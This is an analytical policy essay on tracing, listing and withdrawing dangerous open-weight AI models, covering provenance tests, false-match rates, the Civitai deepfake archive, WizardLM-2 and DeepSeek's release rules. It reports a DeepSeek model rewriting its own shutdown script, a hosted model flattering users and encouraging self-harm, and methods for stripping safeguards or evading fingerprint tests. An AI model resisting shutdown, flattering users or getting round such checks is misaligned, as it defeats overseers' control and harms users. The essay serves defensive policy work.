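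IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations, but only 18 came directly from IBM's model. An office that looked only for W's direct derivatives could miss most of the family. Thirteen of the 18 were compressed copies, and none of those had recorded descendants. This is typical of compressed copies, so the office should spend most of its effort following the fine-tuned models.

The trees contain only what uploaders chose to declare. Bin Adil and Aamir note in *modelDNA* (2026) that the field for the parent is optional and nobody checks it. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models had a parent listed. Some of the others have no parent, so this figure doesn't show how many derivatives are missing.

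Uploaders sometimes name the parent elsewhere on the page. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used 2,055 test cases with the parent field removed, and the remaining text still named the right parent in 54.3% of them. All of these models had a recorded parent, so the text probably helps less with models that don't. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models, more than half of which did not state their licence or how their makers had derived them. The researchers predicted the missing entries from tags and technical settings, which raised the number of derivation chains they could trace step by step from 31,795 to 131,788. These predictions cover how a model was made and can't reveal an undeclared parent.

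W's developer could use the licence to require every derivative to name W, but this condition would probably disappear within a few generations. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15% of parent-child pairs, usually to looser terms and perhaps sometimes in breach of the original. The child's description was also about half as long as the parent's.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so renaming the file doesn't change it. If clinic-helper-v2 has the same hash as W, the clinic has W, because the chance that two different files share a modern hash is negligible. But changing a single weight changes the hash, and so does saving the same weights in another format.

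Suppose people have uploaded 1,000 (an invented number) versions of W: 100 exact copies under new names, 450 compressed copies, 350 fine-tuned models, 60 merges and 40 models trained on W's outputs. Searching for W's hash would find only the 100 exact copies, so coverage is 10%. If other listed models had spread in the same way, a "no record" answer would lower the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 9%.

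The office can improve on this with little work by adding the hashes of the most popular compressed copies to the record. A few of these copies usually account for most downloads, and people pass the files on unchanged. Many fine-tuned models come as adapters, small add-on files that work only with the original model. Horwitz and colleagues found that makers of derivatives of newer models such as Llama 3 overwhelmingly use adapters. A supplier that runs W with an adapter still has W's file on its server, so the hash will match unless the supplier has merged the adapter into the weights.

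A signed release adds proof of who published the file. W's developer signs the hash, and anyone can check the signature. This is most useful when the developer publishes a repaired version of W, because a hospital can confirm that it has the real repair and not an old copy with a new label. Like the hash, the signature stops matching if anyone alters the file. A supplier could sign its own derivative together with a statement that it came from W, which would make the origin hard to deny later, but a supplier that wants to hide W won't sign such a statement.

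### Marks embedded before release

A developer can train a model to give unusual answers to certain secret questions, so that its derivatives give them too. To check a suspected derivative, the office then needs only the questions and a way to submit them.

*From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a mark of this kind in which the answers encode a string of bits. An error-correcting code restores the string if some of the bits come out wrong. In one experiment, the researchers merged marked models with others, giving the marked model 40% of the weight in each merger. The new mark held up across three model families and four merging methods, whereas several older marks degraded sharply. When the marked model contributed very little to the merger, some bits were lost, but the code still corrected them in the cases tested.

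Developers have usually tested marks mainly against fine-tuning. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls it essential to test them against compression and pruning (the removal of less important parts of a model) too, since both alter the weights directly. It also lists merging as a way to attack a mark. A larger problem for W is that its developer can't add a mark to copies that people have already downloaded, and a developer that expects a listing has little reason to add one beforehand. A law could require developers to put a mark in every powerful open-weight model and give the office a copy of the key.

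### Comparing weights

If the clinic sends the file, the office can compare its weights with W's directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of whether two models began training from separate sets of random numbers. A fine-tuned model shares its starting set with the original.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units (14,336 in Meta's Llama 3.1-8B), each with its own list of weights. The order of the units doesn't affect the model's answers. Two developers who start from different random numbers therefore end up with unrelated orders, even if they use the same data. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but normally leaves each one in its place.

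For two models with the same layout, the test has five steps:

1. Within a layer, compare every unit in one model with every unit in the other. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of weights in the same proportions and close to 0 for unrelated lists.
2. Pair the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Check whether the partners have the same positions, using a rank correlation *r*.
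4. Convert *r* into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were unrelated.
5. Combine the p-values from all the layers by adding their logarithms (Fisher's method).

If a layer has *h* units and *d* is the difference in position between a unit and its partner, the correlation is

*r* = 1 − 6Σ*d*<sup>2</sup> / (*h*(*h*<sup>2</sup> − 1)).

In a layer with only four units, if units 1, 2, 3 and 4 pair with units 1, 2, 3 and 4, every *d* is 0 and *r* is 1. If they pair with units 3, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 10 and *r* is 0. A perfect match could be luck with four units, but not with thousands of units in each of 32 layers.

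Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the layout of Llama-7B, which form 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs. For Llama 2 and four of its descendants, the p-values were too small for the software to represent. One of those descendants had received further training equal to 37.5% of Llama 2's own. For Llama 2 and four unrelated models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88, as expected from chance. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly classified them as unrelated.

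The p-values are exact if one of the two models' developers used a standard training method, whatever the other did. The office can therefore rely on the error rate as long as W's developer trained W that way, even if the suspect model's owner lies.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this version of the test by rearranging the model's weights without changing its answers. Zhu and colleagues built a second version, which pairs the units twice, using two different parts of each layer, and checks whether the two pairings agree. It again separated all 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, and it still worked after the researchers replaced and retrained individual layers. It also works on models with different layouts, and it showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had probably used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. But its p-values are no longer exact, and the evidence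 that they behave as they should comes only from the pairs tested.

Neither version detects a model trained only on W's outputs. They also can't show which of two related models came first, so W's harmless parent would match W just as W's derivatives do.

Work in 2026 has made such comparisons faster and extended them. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, reads between 100 and 300 megabytes of a model instead of the full 15 gigabytes, and takes about two minutes. It identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives in a test, and produced no false matches in 107 comparisons of unrelated models. A compressed copy of the model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 for similarity with the original, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model. The tool can also estimate the proportions in which models were merged. It estimated 37%, 35% and 29% for a merged model whose maker had published proportions of 36%,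 34% and 30%. But it needs a list of possible parents, and it found no match for a model whose maker had added layers to the original.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compare models by how their internal signals change from layer to layer. They report that the method still works after fine-tuning, compression, merging and deliberate attempts at evasion. Their experiments covered language models, and the results may not carry over to models that also handle images. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several earlier methods for comparing the internals of text models worked poorly on models that also handle images.

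No method can rule out evasion. Bin Adil and Aamir cite published attacks that defeated fingerprints researchers had believed robust, and they do not claim to catch someone willing to do substantial retraining. Evasion matters more for the police than for the clinic, because a criminal group that expects an investigation has a reason to disguise W, while a supplier that compressed it to save money had none.

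### Comparing outputs

Suppose the supplier keeps clinic-helper-v2 on its own server and won't hand over the file. The office can still ask it questions. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs nothing else:

1. Send W and the suspect the same short, random prompts. The next word should be hard to guess, so "To be or not to" would be useless.
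2. Calculate μ, the share of prompts on which both models produce the same next token (a word or part of a word).
3. Calculate the same share for the suspect and each of several control models, which should resemble W in purpose but can't be the suspect's ancestors.
4. Report a match only if μ is significantly higher than the share for every control.

For *T* prompts, a standard way to compare μ with a control's share μ<sub>c</sub> is

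*z* = (μ − μ<sub>c</sub>) / √(2*m*(1 − *m*)/*T*),

where *m* is the average of the two shares. Suppose the suspect agrees with W on 420 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 300. Then *z* is about 5.6, and the probability of so large a gap by luck is roughly 1 in 100 million. If it agreed with W on only 310, *z* would be about 0.5, and the gap would mean nothing.

Each extra control adds another opportunity for an error due to chance, so the test uses stricter thresholds when there are more controls. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be below 0.005, the next below 0.0056, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. This keeps the overall risk of such an error at 5%.

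Nikolić and colleagues tested more than 600 models from Hugging Face in two collections, one with 10 possible parents and models of 1 to 4 billion weights, and another with 57 possible parents and smaller, more varied models. Precision is the share of reported matches that were correct, and recall is the share of real derivatives that the test found.

| Prompts | Precision, larger models | Recall, larger models | Precision, smaller models | Recall, smaller models |
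|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

More prompts improved recall but lowered precision. With enough prompts, the test picks up slight similarities between unrelated models that learned from similar text. The 1 in 100 million in the example is therefore only the chance of being misled by the choice of prompts. It leaves out the chance that another developer independently built a model that answers much as W does, and using more prompts doesn't reduce that chance.

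The choice of controls matters for the same reason. With only four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and to below 10% for the more varied collection. If clinic-helper-v2 specialises in medicine, the office needs medical models as controls, or any two medical models may look related. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test. W would probably be far larger than any model they tested.

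*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that methods that use only a model's outputs are generally less reliable than those with access to its weights, because outputs vary more. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) showed that independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its derivative.

Their alternative uses the order of the training data. Models assign slightly higher probabilities to text from late in training than to text from early on, and derivatives inherit this pattern. The tester measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of W's training passages, and checks whether the probabilities rise with the passages' position in W's training. If W's developer shuffled the passages, an unrelated model could show this trend only by chance, so the p-value is exact. Kuditipudi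 and colleagues tried this on just over 40 fine-tuned models and got p-values of roughly 1 in 100 million or less for all but six. The three hardest to detect had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that hiding the pattern by fine-tuning also degrades the model.

The method also suggested that the developer of one widely used research model had documented the wrong training data. The main obstacle is that the tester needs the training order, which few companies publish. W's developer could give the office part of that order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, in confidence.

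### False matches among two million models

The clinic has one file to check, but the office will also want to search hosting sites for W's derivatives. That means comparing W with about two million unrelated models, so an error rate that is harmless for one file would produce many false matches.

Return to the 1,000 versions of W. The 40 trained on its outputs are invisible to a comparison of weights. If the comparison finds 95% of the other 960, it produces 912 true matches. The number of false ones depends on the false-match rate:

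| False-match rate | Expected false matches | Share of matches that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20,000 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | 31% |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 | 99.8% |
| 5 in 100 million | 0.1 | 99.99% |

With a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, more than two thirds of the matches would be wrong, even though that rate would be excellent for most medical tests. To reduce the expected number of false matches to 0.1, the office would need a rate of 1 in 20 million when searching for one listed model, or 1 in 4 billion when searching for 200.

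Trials can't easily establish rates this low. Bin Adil and Aamir found no false matches in 107 comparisons, but the true rate could still be almost 3%, which would mean more than 50,000 false matches on the whole site. Demonstrating a rate of 5 in 100 million by trial alone would take about 60 million comparisons of unrelated models without an error.

An exact p-value avoids this problem because the error rate follows from the mathematics. The office can set its threshold at 5 in 100 million and miss few true matches, since the related models in Zhu and colleagues' experiments had p-values far below that. The same threshold would work for Kuditipudi and colleagues' method, although it would miss a handful of their derivatives. It would not work for Nikolić and colleagues' test, because those p-values don't account for resemblance between unrelated models.

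The office could use a quick tool first and run the exact test only on the models it flags. At two minutes each, reading two million models would take 100 computers about four weeks. The office could store the resulting fingerprints in about three terabytes, so for the next listing it would only need to download models uploaded since then.

### What a wrong match costs

Wrongly matching a model to W means accusing its owner of distributing something dangerous and of secretly copying it. Hosting sites may remove the model, customers may leave, and W's developer may sue over the licence. Nikolić and colleagues add that a company might have to withdraw its product and retrain it from a different parent model.

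Most of the 2,000 wrongly matched models would have few users. But if 100 of them were in commercial products, and each owner lost $500,000 before the office corrected the mistake, their losses would total $50 million. Owners can appeal, as any listed developer can, but a volunteer who uploaded a model two years ago may never see the notice.

Even an unproven match can do damage. In July 2025 an anonymous group published a correlation of 0.927 between certain weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that people argued about the number for days before anyone compared it with the figures for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. The repository that held the analysis went offline, and no neutral party could rerun the calculations.

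Bin Adil and Aamir conclude that a false accusation is worse than a missed match, and set their tool to give no verdict when the result is uncertain. This is right for a public accusation but may be wrong for a warning to a clinic, because an unrecognised copy of W could hurt patients, while a false alarm would cause a few days' inconvenience. The office can use two thresholds. A match at 1 in 1,000 would be enough to write privately to the owner and ask where the model came from. Before naming the model in public, the office would need a match at the far stricter threshold, a repeat of the comparison by a second team, and the owner's reply.

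It would also require a test of the model itself. A derivative of W may have lost the skill W was listed for, and a sibling may never have had it. If the weights of clinic-helper-v2 match W's, the office can tell the clinic that the file is related to a listed model, that nobody has tested this version yet, and that the safest course is to disconnect it from the network until somebody has.

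## What fails once a system has been redistributed

Suppose the office calls the clinic after finding that clinic-helper-v2 came from W. The technician who installed the file also set up computers at six other clinics and posted the file on a forum, and nobody has a list of who downloaded it. The office now knows what the file is, but most of the scheme also depends on knowing where the copies are, who is responsible for them and who is using them.

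### Copying, fine-tuning and passing on

When someone copies a system to another computer, the record stays accurate because the same weights behave the same way under the same settings. But the office no longer knows where the system is.

ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. The model did this 12% of the time with the provider's filters running and 40% of the time without them. Those filters stay on the provider's servers when someone downloads the weights, so a listing based on the online service would have understated the downloaded model's rate by a factor of more than three. Each entry in the record should therefore state whether the testers had the filters on.

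Fine-tuning changes the model itself, which can make the record false. The new version may be more dangerous than W. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can bring out harmful behaviour. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, add that standard tests often miss the change. A supplier that trains W on cardiology letters may therefore weaken the model's refusals without finding out. The new version may also be safer than W. If heavy training on appointment letters has destroyed the model's ability to break into networks, a listing that covers the new version drives away the supplier's customers without protecting anyone.

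Redistribution means passing the file on, changed or unchanged, to people the developer has no record of, so the developer cannot list everyone who needs the warning. Suppose W's developer warns everyone who downloaded W directly, and each person who passed the file on has a 70% chance of passing on the warning too. A user four steps further along then has a 24% chance (0.7<sup>4</sup>) of receiving it, and a user ten steps further along has a 3% chance. Some families of models on Hugging Face span nearly 40 generations.

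The table covers each feature of the scheme. "No further loss" means that fine-tuning without any copying does not make that feature worse.

| Feature | H | W after copying | W after fine-tuning | W after redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named subject | Holds if the developer reports each new version | Holds by hash, even under a new name | Weakens, since the name may stay while the behaviour changes | Fails if uploaders drop the name |
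| Known location | Holds | Fails | No further loss | Fails, and the copies keep spreading |
| Reachable owner | Holds | Weakens, since the developer has no control over the copy | Passes to whoever changed the model | Fails for anonymous uploaders |
| List of recipients | Holds, through the customer list | Holds in part, if the download site kept records | No further loss, but the advice may no longer fit | Fails |
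| Confidential tier | Holds for a few hosts | Weakens as the holders multiply | Weakens, since everyone who changed W needs the details | Fails, since attackers may be among the holders |
| Correction of the record | Holds | Holds, since the file never changes | Fails until somebody tests the new version | Weakens, since old warnings keep circulating |
| Withdrawal | Works within hours | Stops new downloads only | Leaves changed versions online | Fails |

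H would move into W's columns on the day somebody stole its weights.

The entry for a reachable owner may overrate W, because a developer who is easy to find may still not answer. Mindgard, a company that tests the defences of AI systems, got past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and told Moonshot. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Mindgard had not heard back. Even a reply would have helped only people who download a later, repaired version.

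W has one advantage over H. A finding about one exact file of W remains true as long as the file exists, whereas H's developer can replace the model overnight and make last week's test result obsolete.

Hosted and open-weight models differ most in whether the developer can withdraw them. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. OpenAI restored the previous version of its hosted model GPT-4o after outsiders found that an April 2025 update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering the file, which would make it harder to get, but existing copies would still work. Anthropic, by contrast, switched off Fable 5 for every user in one evening.

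### Civitai's ban and the copies on Hugging Face

The best-documented failure of a withdrawal involves image models. Civitai is a site where people share models that generate pictures, many of them small add-on files that let a general image model draw one particular person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making pictures of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Of roughly 2,000 models examined closely, 96% depicted women. The people depicted ranged from world-famous actresses to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Many of the models had labels that suggested sexual use, although Civitai's rules forbade sexual images of real people.

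In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people altogether. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the site cited pressure from its payment processors and new laws in America and Europe. In its press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), the Oxford team welcomed the decision, which would take down all 35,000 models in its study. Wagner and Cetinic (2025), of the University of Zurich, later counted at least 50,000 deleted models. Their total is higher probably because the Oxford team had relied mainly on models labelled "Celebrity".

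According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Civitai indicated earlier in May, before the ban, that payment companies were forcing it to change its rules, and users began to organise an archive on the chat service Discord. The archiving sped up after Civitai announced the ban and gave the original uploaders a short period before it removed their models. Hundreds of people joined the channel, and some shared a program that moved models from Civitai to Hugging Face in batches. By July, more than 5,000 of the models were on Hugging Face, about a tenth of the number deleted.

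The archivists gave the copies names such as "LORA" (a common type of add-on file) or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for an actress's name would not find the model of her. They then built a separate website where visitors could look up a model by its old name, old link or hash and get a description, sample pictures and links to the copies.

The archive site is a form of request-based disclosure that serves misuse. It keeps a record with exact identifiers that anyone can query. Its locations are also up to date, because the people who move the files want other users to find them. An official record would lack current locations, because most of those people don't want a listing office to find them.

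The new names also made it harder for the women depicted to find models of themselves. While the models were on Civitai, a woman could search for her own name and complain about what she found. After the move, she would have had to know that the archive site existed and look herself up there.

Hugging Face could have found many of the copies without new technology. The Zurich researchers gave 404 Media a spreadsheet with the name, old link and hash of every deleted model, and the reporter found copies by typing these details into the archive site. Copying doesn't change a hash, so Hugging Face could have automatically compared the whole spreadsheet with its own files.

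Hugging Face relied on complaints instead, and a complaint leads a site to remove, at best, the files it names. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the company's spokeswoman asked people to flag anything that broke its rules, which prohibit sexual content created without explicit consent. Transformer sent the company links to the models in its article. By 24 July 2025, Hugging Face had removed only some of them and had not banned the accounts that had uploaded the most.

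Civitai's ban probably still reduced the harm. Casual users could no longer find these models with an ordinary search, and 404 Media found only a tenth of the deleted models on Hugging Face. But the ban did nothing about the copies from 15 million earlier downloads, and anyone with a few pictures of a woman could still make a new model of her on a home computer in about 15 minutes.

The grace period was fair to the uploaders, as a hearing is to a developer, but archivists also learned from it how quickly they had to work. For an open-weight model, a site should stop new downloads on the day it gives notice, and decide about deletion after it has heard from the owner. If the owner wins, the site has withheld a file for two weeks, which does much less harm than deleting it wrongly.

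### The withdrawal of WizardLM-2

An earlier case shows that a developer may have only hours to withdraw a model before others copy it. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, an open-weight language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a compulsory test for toxic output, such as insults and threats. They apologised in a post that Android Authority reproduced. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face.

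The withdrawal had more effect on people who had nothing to do with WizardLM-2. The team also hid its older models and datasets, which had more than 100,000 downloads a month in total. Hugging Face, which hosted the official files, warned that some demonstrations built on the older releases would fail. It had no agreed way to find out what was happening, and said it was still trying to reach the author and Microsoft.

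OctoAI, one of the companies that kept running WizardLM-2, offered it to customers as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". A customer who had read about the withdrawal would not have recognised the model by that name. OctoAI observed that the deletion had increased interest in the model because people assumed it must be toxic.

OctoAI then had a testing firm, Vijil, run the kind of test that Microsoft's team had missed. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, and its parent model, which Microsoft had fine-tuned to make it, scored 89.46. The score is a plain average over nine categories, and WizardLM-2 did worse than its parent in only one, a set of 50 hostile prompts on which it failed two and the parent failed none. OctoAI was selling access to the model and had a reason to welcome a good result, and a test for rudeness doesn't measure skill at hacking. But the result does show how a record can be too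 harsh, because an office that had given WizardLM-2 its parent's score would have marked it down for faults that fine-tuning had largely removed.

### Versions without safeguards

Fine-tuned versions often refuse less than their parents, because some people deliberately remove a model's trained refusals and share the result. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under one common label for such versions. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) reports that the site held over 2.9 million models in July 2026, so these are about 0.3% of the total. The count is rough because it includes compressed copies of one model separately and misses a version that its uploader called "Test model".

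Peter Garraghan, who founded Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a version like this. That may not be true of obscure models, but an office should assume it is true of any model dangerous enough to list.

So although a failed safeguard is a good reason to list H, it is a poor reason to list an open-weight model such as W, whose safeguards protect people only from users who haven't removed them. The office should therefore test W as though it had no safeguards, and list it for what it can do or for harm it has already caused.

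### Decisions before release

Most of the features in the table still hold for W on the day before its release. The developer has the only copy, knows where it is, and can decide not to release it. DeepSeek published its rules for that decision on 3 December 2026.

DeepSeek will assess each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area it compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed models, which their developers offer only as online services. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and ChinaTechNews describe three levels:

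| Level | How capable the model is in that area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a release in phases, and approval by its ethics committee |
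| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The committee's approval and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

DeepSeek rates each area separately, so a model with mediocre overall scores can still reach L3 for cyberattacks. Approval for the online service does not cover publishing the weights. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that every model DeepSeek intends to publish must be tested without the filters that protect the online service. These rules are sensible and directly address the gap between 12% and 40% in Concordia's test.

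The comparison with other open models is weaker. Like the draft severity framework for jailbreaks, it lets the standard drift as models improve. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 50 on a test of hacking skill, and each of the next ten releases raises the record by 2 points. The record is then 70, so a model that scores 69 is L1 and needs no analysis against the red lines, although it would have been L2 or L3 at the start. DeepSeek could correct this by comparing every model with its red lines, whatever other companies have released.

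Outsiders will also find the rules hard to check. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and ChinaTechNews notes that it has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as safety, legal, product and operations, with outside experts when needed. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

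The policy governs whether DeepSeek releases a model but barely covers who is told about the danger. Future releases will come with a statement of the risks the company assessed and its reasons for publishing. That statement will be published with the weights, so a hospital can read it no sooner than an attacker can. If DeepSeek sent its L2 and L3 assessments to a listing body a month before release, the body could warn defenders while the weights were still private.

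A developer can also create this interval by releasing in stages. Casper and colleagues describe arrangements in which the developer first gives people limited access, watches for unexpected uses, and only then decides whether to release the weights. During those weeks, W would be a hosted system with logs and a customer list.

Before release, a developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and this protection can carry over to every copy. Several groups have used such filtering to greatly reduce what models know about biological weapons. One of them spent less than 1% of the training computation on it, although the filter also removed many harmless documents. Another group's version did not work on gpt-oss. It is uncertain whether filtering can help much with hacking, because defenders need most of the same knowledge as attackers.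 Where filtering works, someone who wants the capability has to teach it to the model, which takes more effort than removing a refusal.

### Duties on hosting sites

After release, the companies that store and run copies of W are the closest equivalent to an owner who can be reached. For the copies that run on these companies' own computers, the scheme works much as it does for H.

Bouchaud and Semenzin, who work for the non-profit AI Forensics, studied this kind of hosting in June 2026. Hugging Face lets people run models in a browser through free demonstrations called Spaces. The researchers found code for checking outputs in only 3% of the most popular Spaces that generate content, and code for checking requests in none. They gave nine leading image-editing models an artificial picture of a person and asked for a topless version, and seven produced one. They also ran their own image-editing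 Spaces for a week, which returned only error messages. Of the 1,081 distinct requests these Spaces received, 73% were sexual, and most of those sought to undress or sexualise the person in the picture. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of all requests, so warning only celebrities would have missed almost everybody at risk.

Hugging Face can add a filter to a Space or switch the Space off, but nobody can add a filter to a file on a stranger's computer. The European Union's ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems designed to make such images and systems without reasonable safeguards against making them. Bouchaud and Semenzin say it targets the companies that develop these systems and the people who use them. It is less clear how far the ban applies to a site that only stores files.

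A law on listed models could give large hosting sites four duties:

1. Compare every upload with the hashes of listed models and their common copies, and look again whenever the office adds an entry.
2. Stop new downloads of a newly listed model if the office asks for this, while the office hears the developer.
3. Keep a page at the old address after removing a model, with the reason and advice for people who still have it.
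4. Send the office's warnings to everyone who downloaded the model while logged in, and to the owners of models that declare it as an ancestor.

The first duty would have caught exact copies of Civitai's models even under new names, but a small change to a file would defeat it, and the site would then need slower methods that compare weights. Under the third, users of WizardLM-2 would have learned why it had disappeared. Under the fourth, a warning doesn't have to pass through a long chain of people, because the site can write to the tenth generation of recipients as easily as to the first.

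The office should give the list of hashes to the sites, not to the public. Together with a catalogue of renamed files, a public list would help people find copies of W, as the archive site did for Civitai's models.

These duties work only on sites that obey the law. The people who built the Civitai archive could move it to a site in another country, or pass the files directly to one another. The Oxford researchers counted only models that anyone could download, so their figure of 35,000 excludes any that private groups were already exchanging. A duty on the large sites would still mean fewer people come across a dangerous model by chance, and it would reach ordinary businesses, which mostly download from well-known sites.

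### Warnings about a capability

The office can send a warning that leaves out names, like the one from the Five Eyes agencies, without having a list of holders or being able to trace a file to the system it derives from. It can also send the warning before W exists, by forecasting from hosted models.

Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are six to twelve months behind the best closed ones. If a laboratory finds in December 2026 that H can break into a hospital's network unaided, hospitals should expect a downloadable model with the same skill between June and December 2027. A hospital that needs nine months to replace an old records server would have enough time if it were warned in December 2026 and the gap were twelve months. If the gap were six months, it would be exposed for three. If it were warned only on the day of W's release, it would be exposed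 for all nine.

Defenders need this head start because they are slower than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

### Tests by the people who hold a copy

The office can't test every fine-tuned version of W, but each version has at least one holder who can test it. In July 2026 the cloud company Ubicloud published *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra*, which it had commissioned from a testing firm, Superagent. OctoAI had done much the same for WizardLM-2 two years earlier. Such a test applies to the copy that customers use, so it remains valid even when the official record omits that copy or describes it incorrectly.

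The supplier of clinic-helper-v2 should test the model after every round of fine-tuning, even those that seem harmless. To check for a danger to patients, it could give the model 1,000 realistic notes and have a pharmacist check the doses in its replies. If the pharmacist finds no errors, the supplier can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3 in 1,000 (for *n* trials without an error, the limit is roughly 3/*n*). At that limit, a clinic that sends 10,000 such messages a month could still send up to 30 wrong doses. To bring the limit down to one a month, the supplier would need 30,000 trials without an error.

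The office could publish a standard set of notes for this purpose, so that suppliers don't each invent an easy test. It should not publish a standard test of hacking skill, since attackers could use it to find the most capable of W's descendants. Holders could instead send their versions to a government laboratory to be tested for hacking skill. A clinic doesn't have the staff or money to do any of this testing, but it can reasonably refuse to buy from a supplier that hasn't done it.

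### The case for open weights

W's weak columns in the table could be read as an argument for banning open-weight models. Microsoft and other companies argued against that conclusion in a letter published on 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The letter had 25 signatories at first (Lichtenberg, 2026), and Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). CBS News counted more than 70 companies among the signatories, and by 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed.

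Their argument is partly economic. Open weights let a small company or a university build on an advanced model without training one, and competition keeps prices down. Customers also keep control of the software. A hospital that runs W on its own server doesn't have to send patients' notes to anyone, and no developer or government can switch the software off overnight, which is what happened to the users of Fable 5.

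The signatories also argue that open weights make people safer. If attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and respond. Outsiders can examine an open model and find its faults, while a closed model can fail in ways only its developer can see. Relying on a few closed models also means one failure affects many people. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of the weights after release, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

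Hugging Face supplied the best evidence for the point about defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, its staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards wrongly classified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead, including GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The critic quoted by The Next Web calls this overstated.

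Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to hinder the development of safeguards as to help it. Amodei warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and many signatories sell the chips, computers and services that open ones run on.

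How much an open model helps defenders depends on who they are. Hugging Face has engineers who can set one up during an emergency, but a rural clinic does not. Developers can also give trusted defenders a closed model with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, without giving it to attackers. But someone has to choose those defenders in advance, and a company that discovers a break-in may not be among them.

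The argument about inspection is stronger and bears directly on listing. Anyone who doubts CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 can repeat the tests on the same file. Nobody outside Anthropic and the government could do that for Fable 5 with its safeguards removed, which is partly why their dispute was so hard to settle. The signatories ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". A public record with its evidence attached would meet that request only after a model had caused harm. For W, that could mean waiting until somebody had used it to attack a hospital, when the office could no longer get the copies back.
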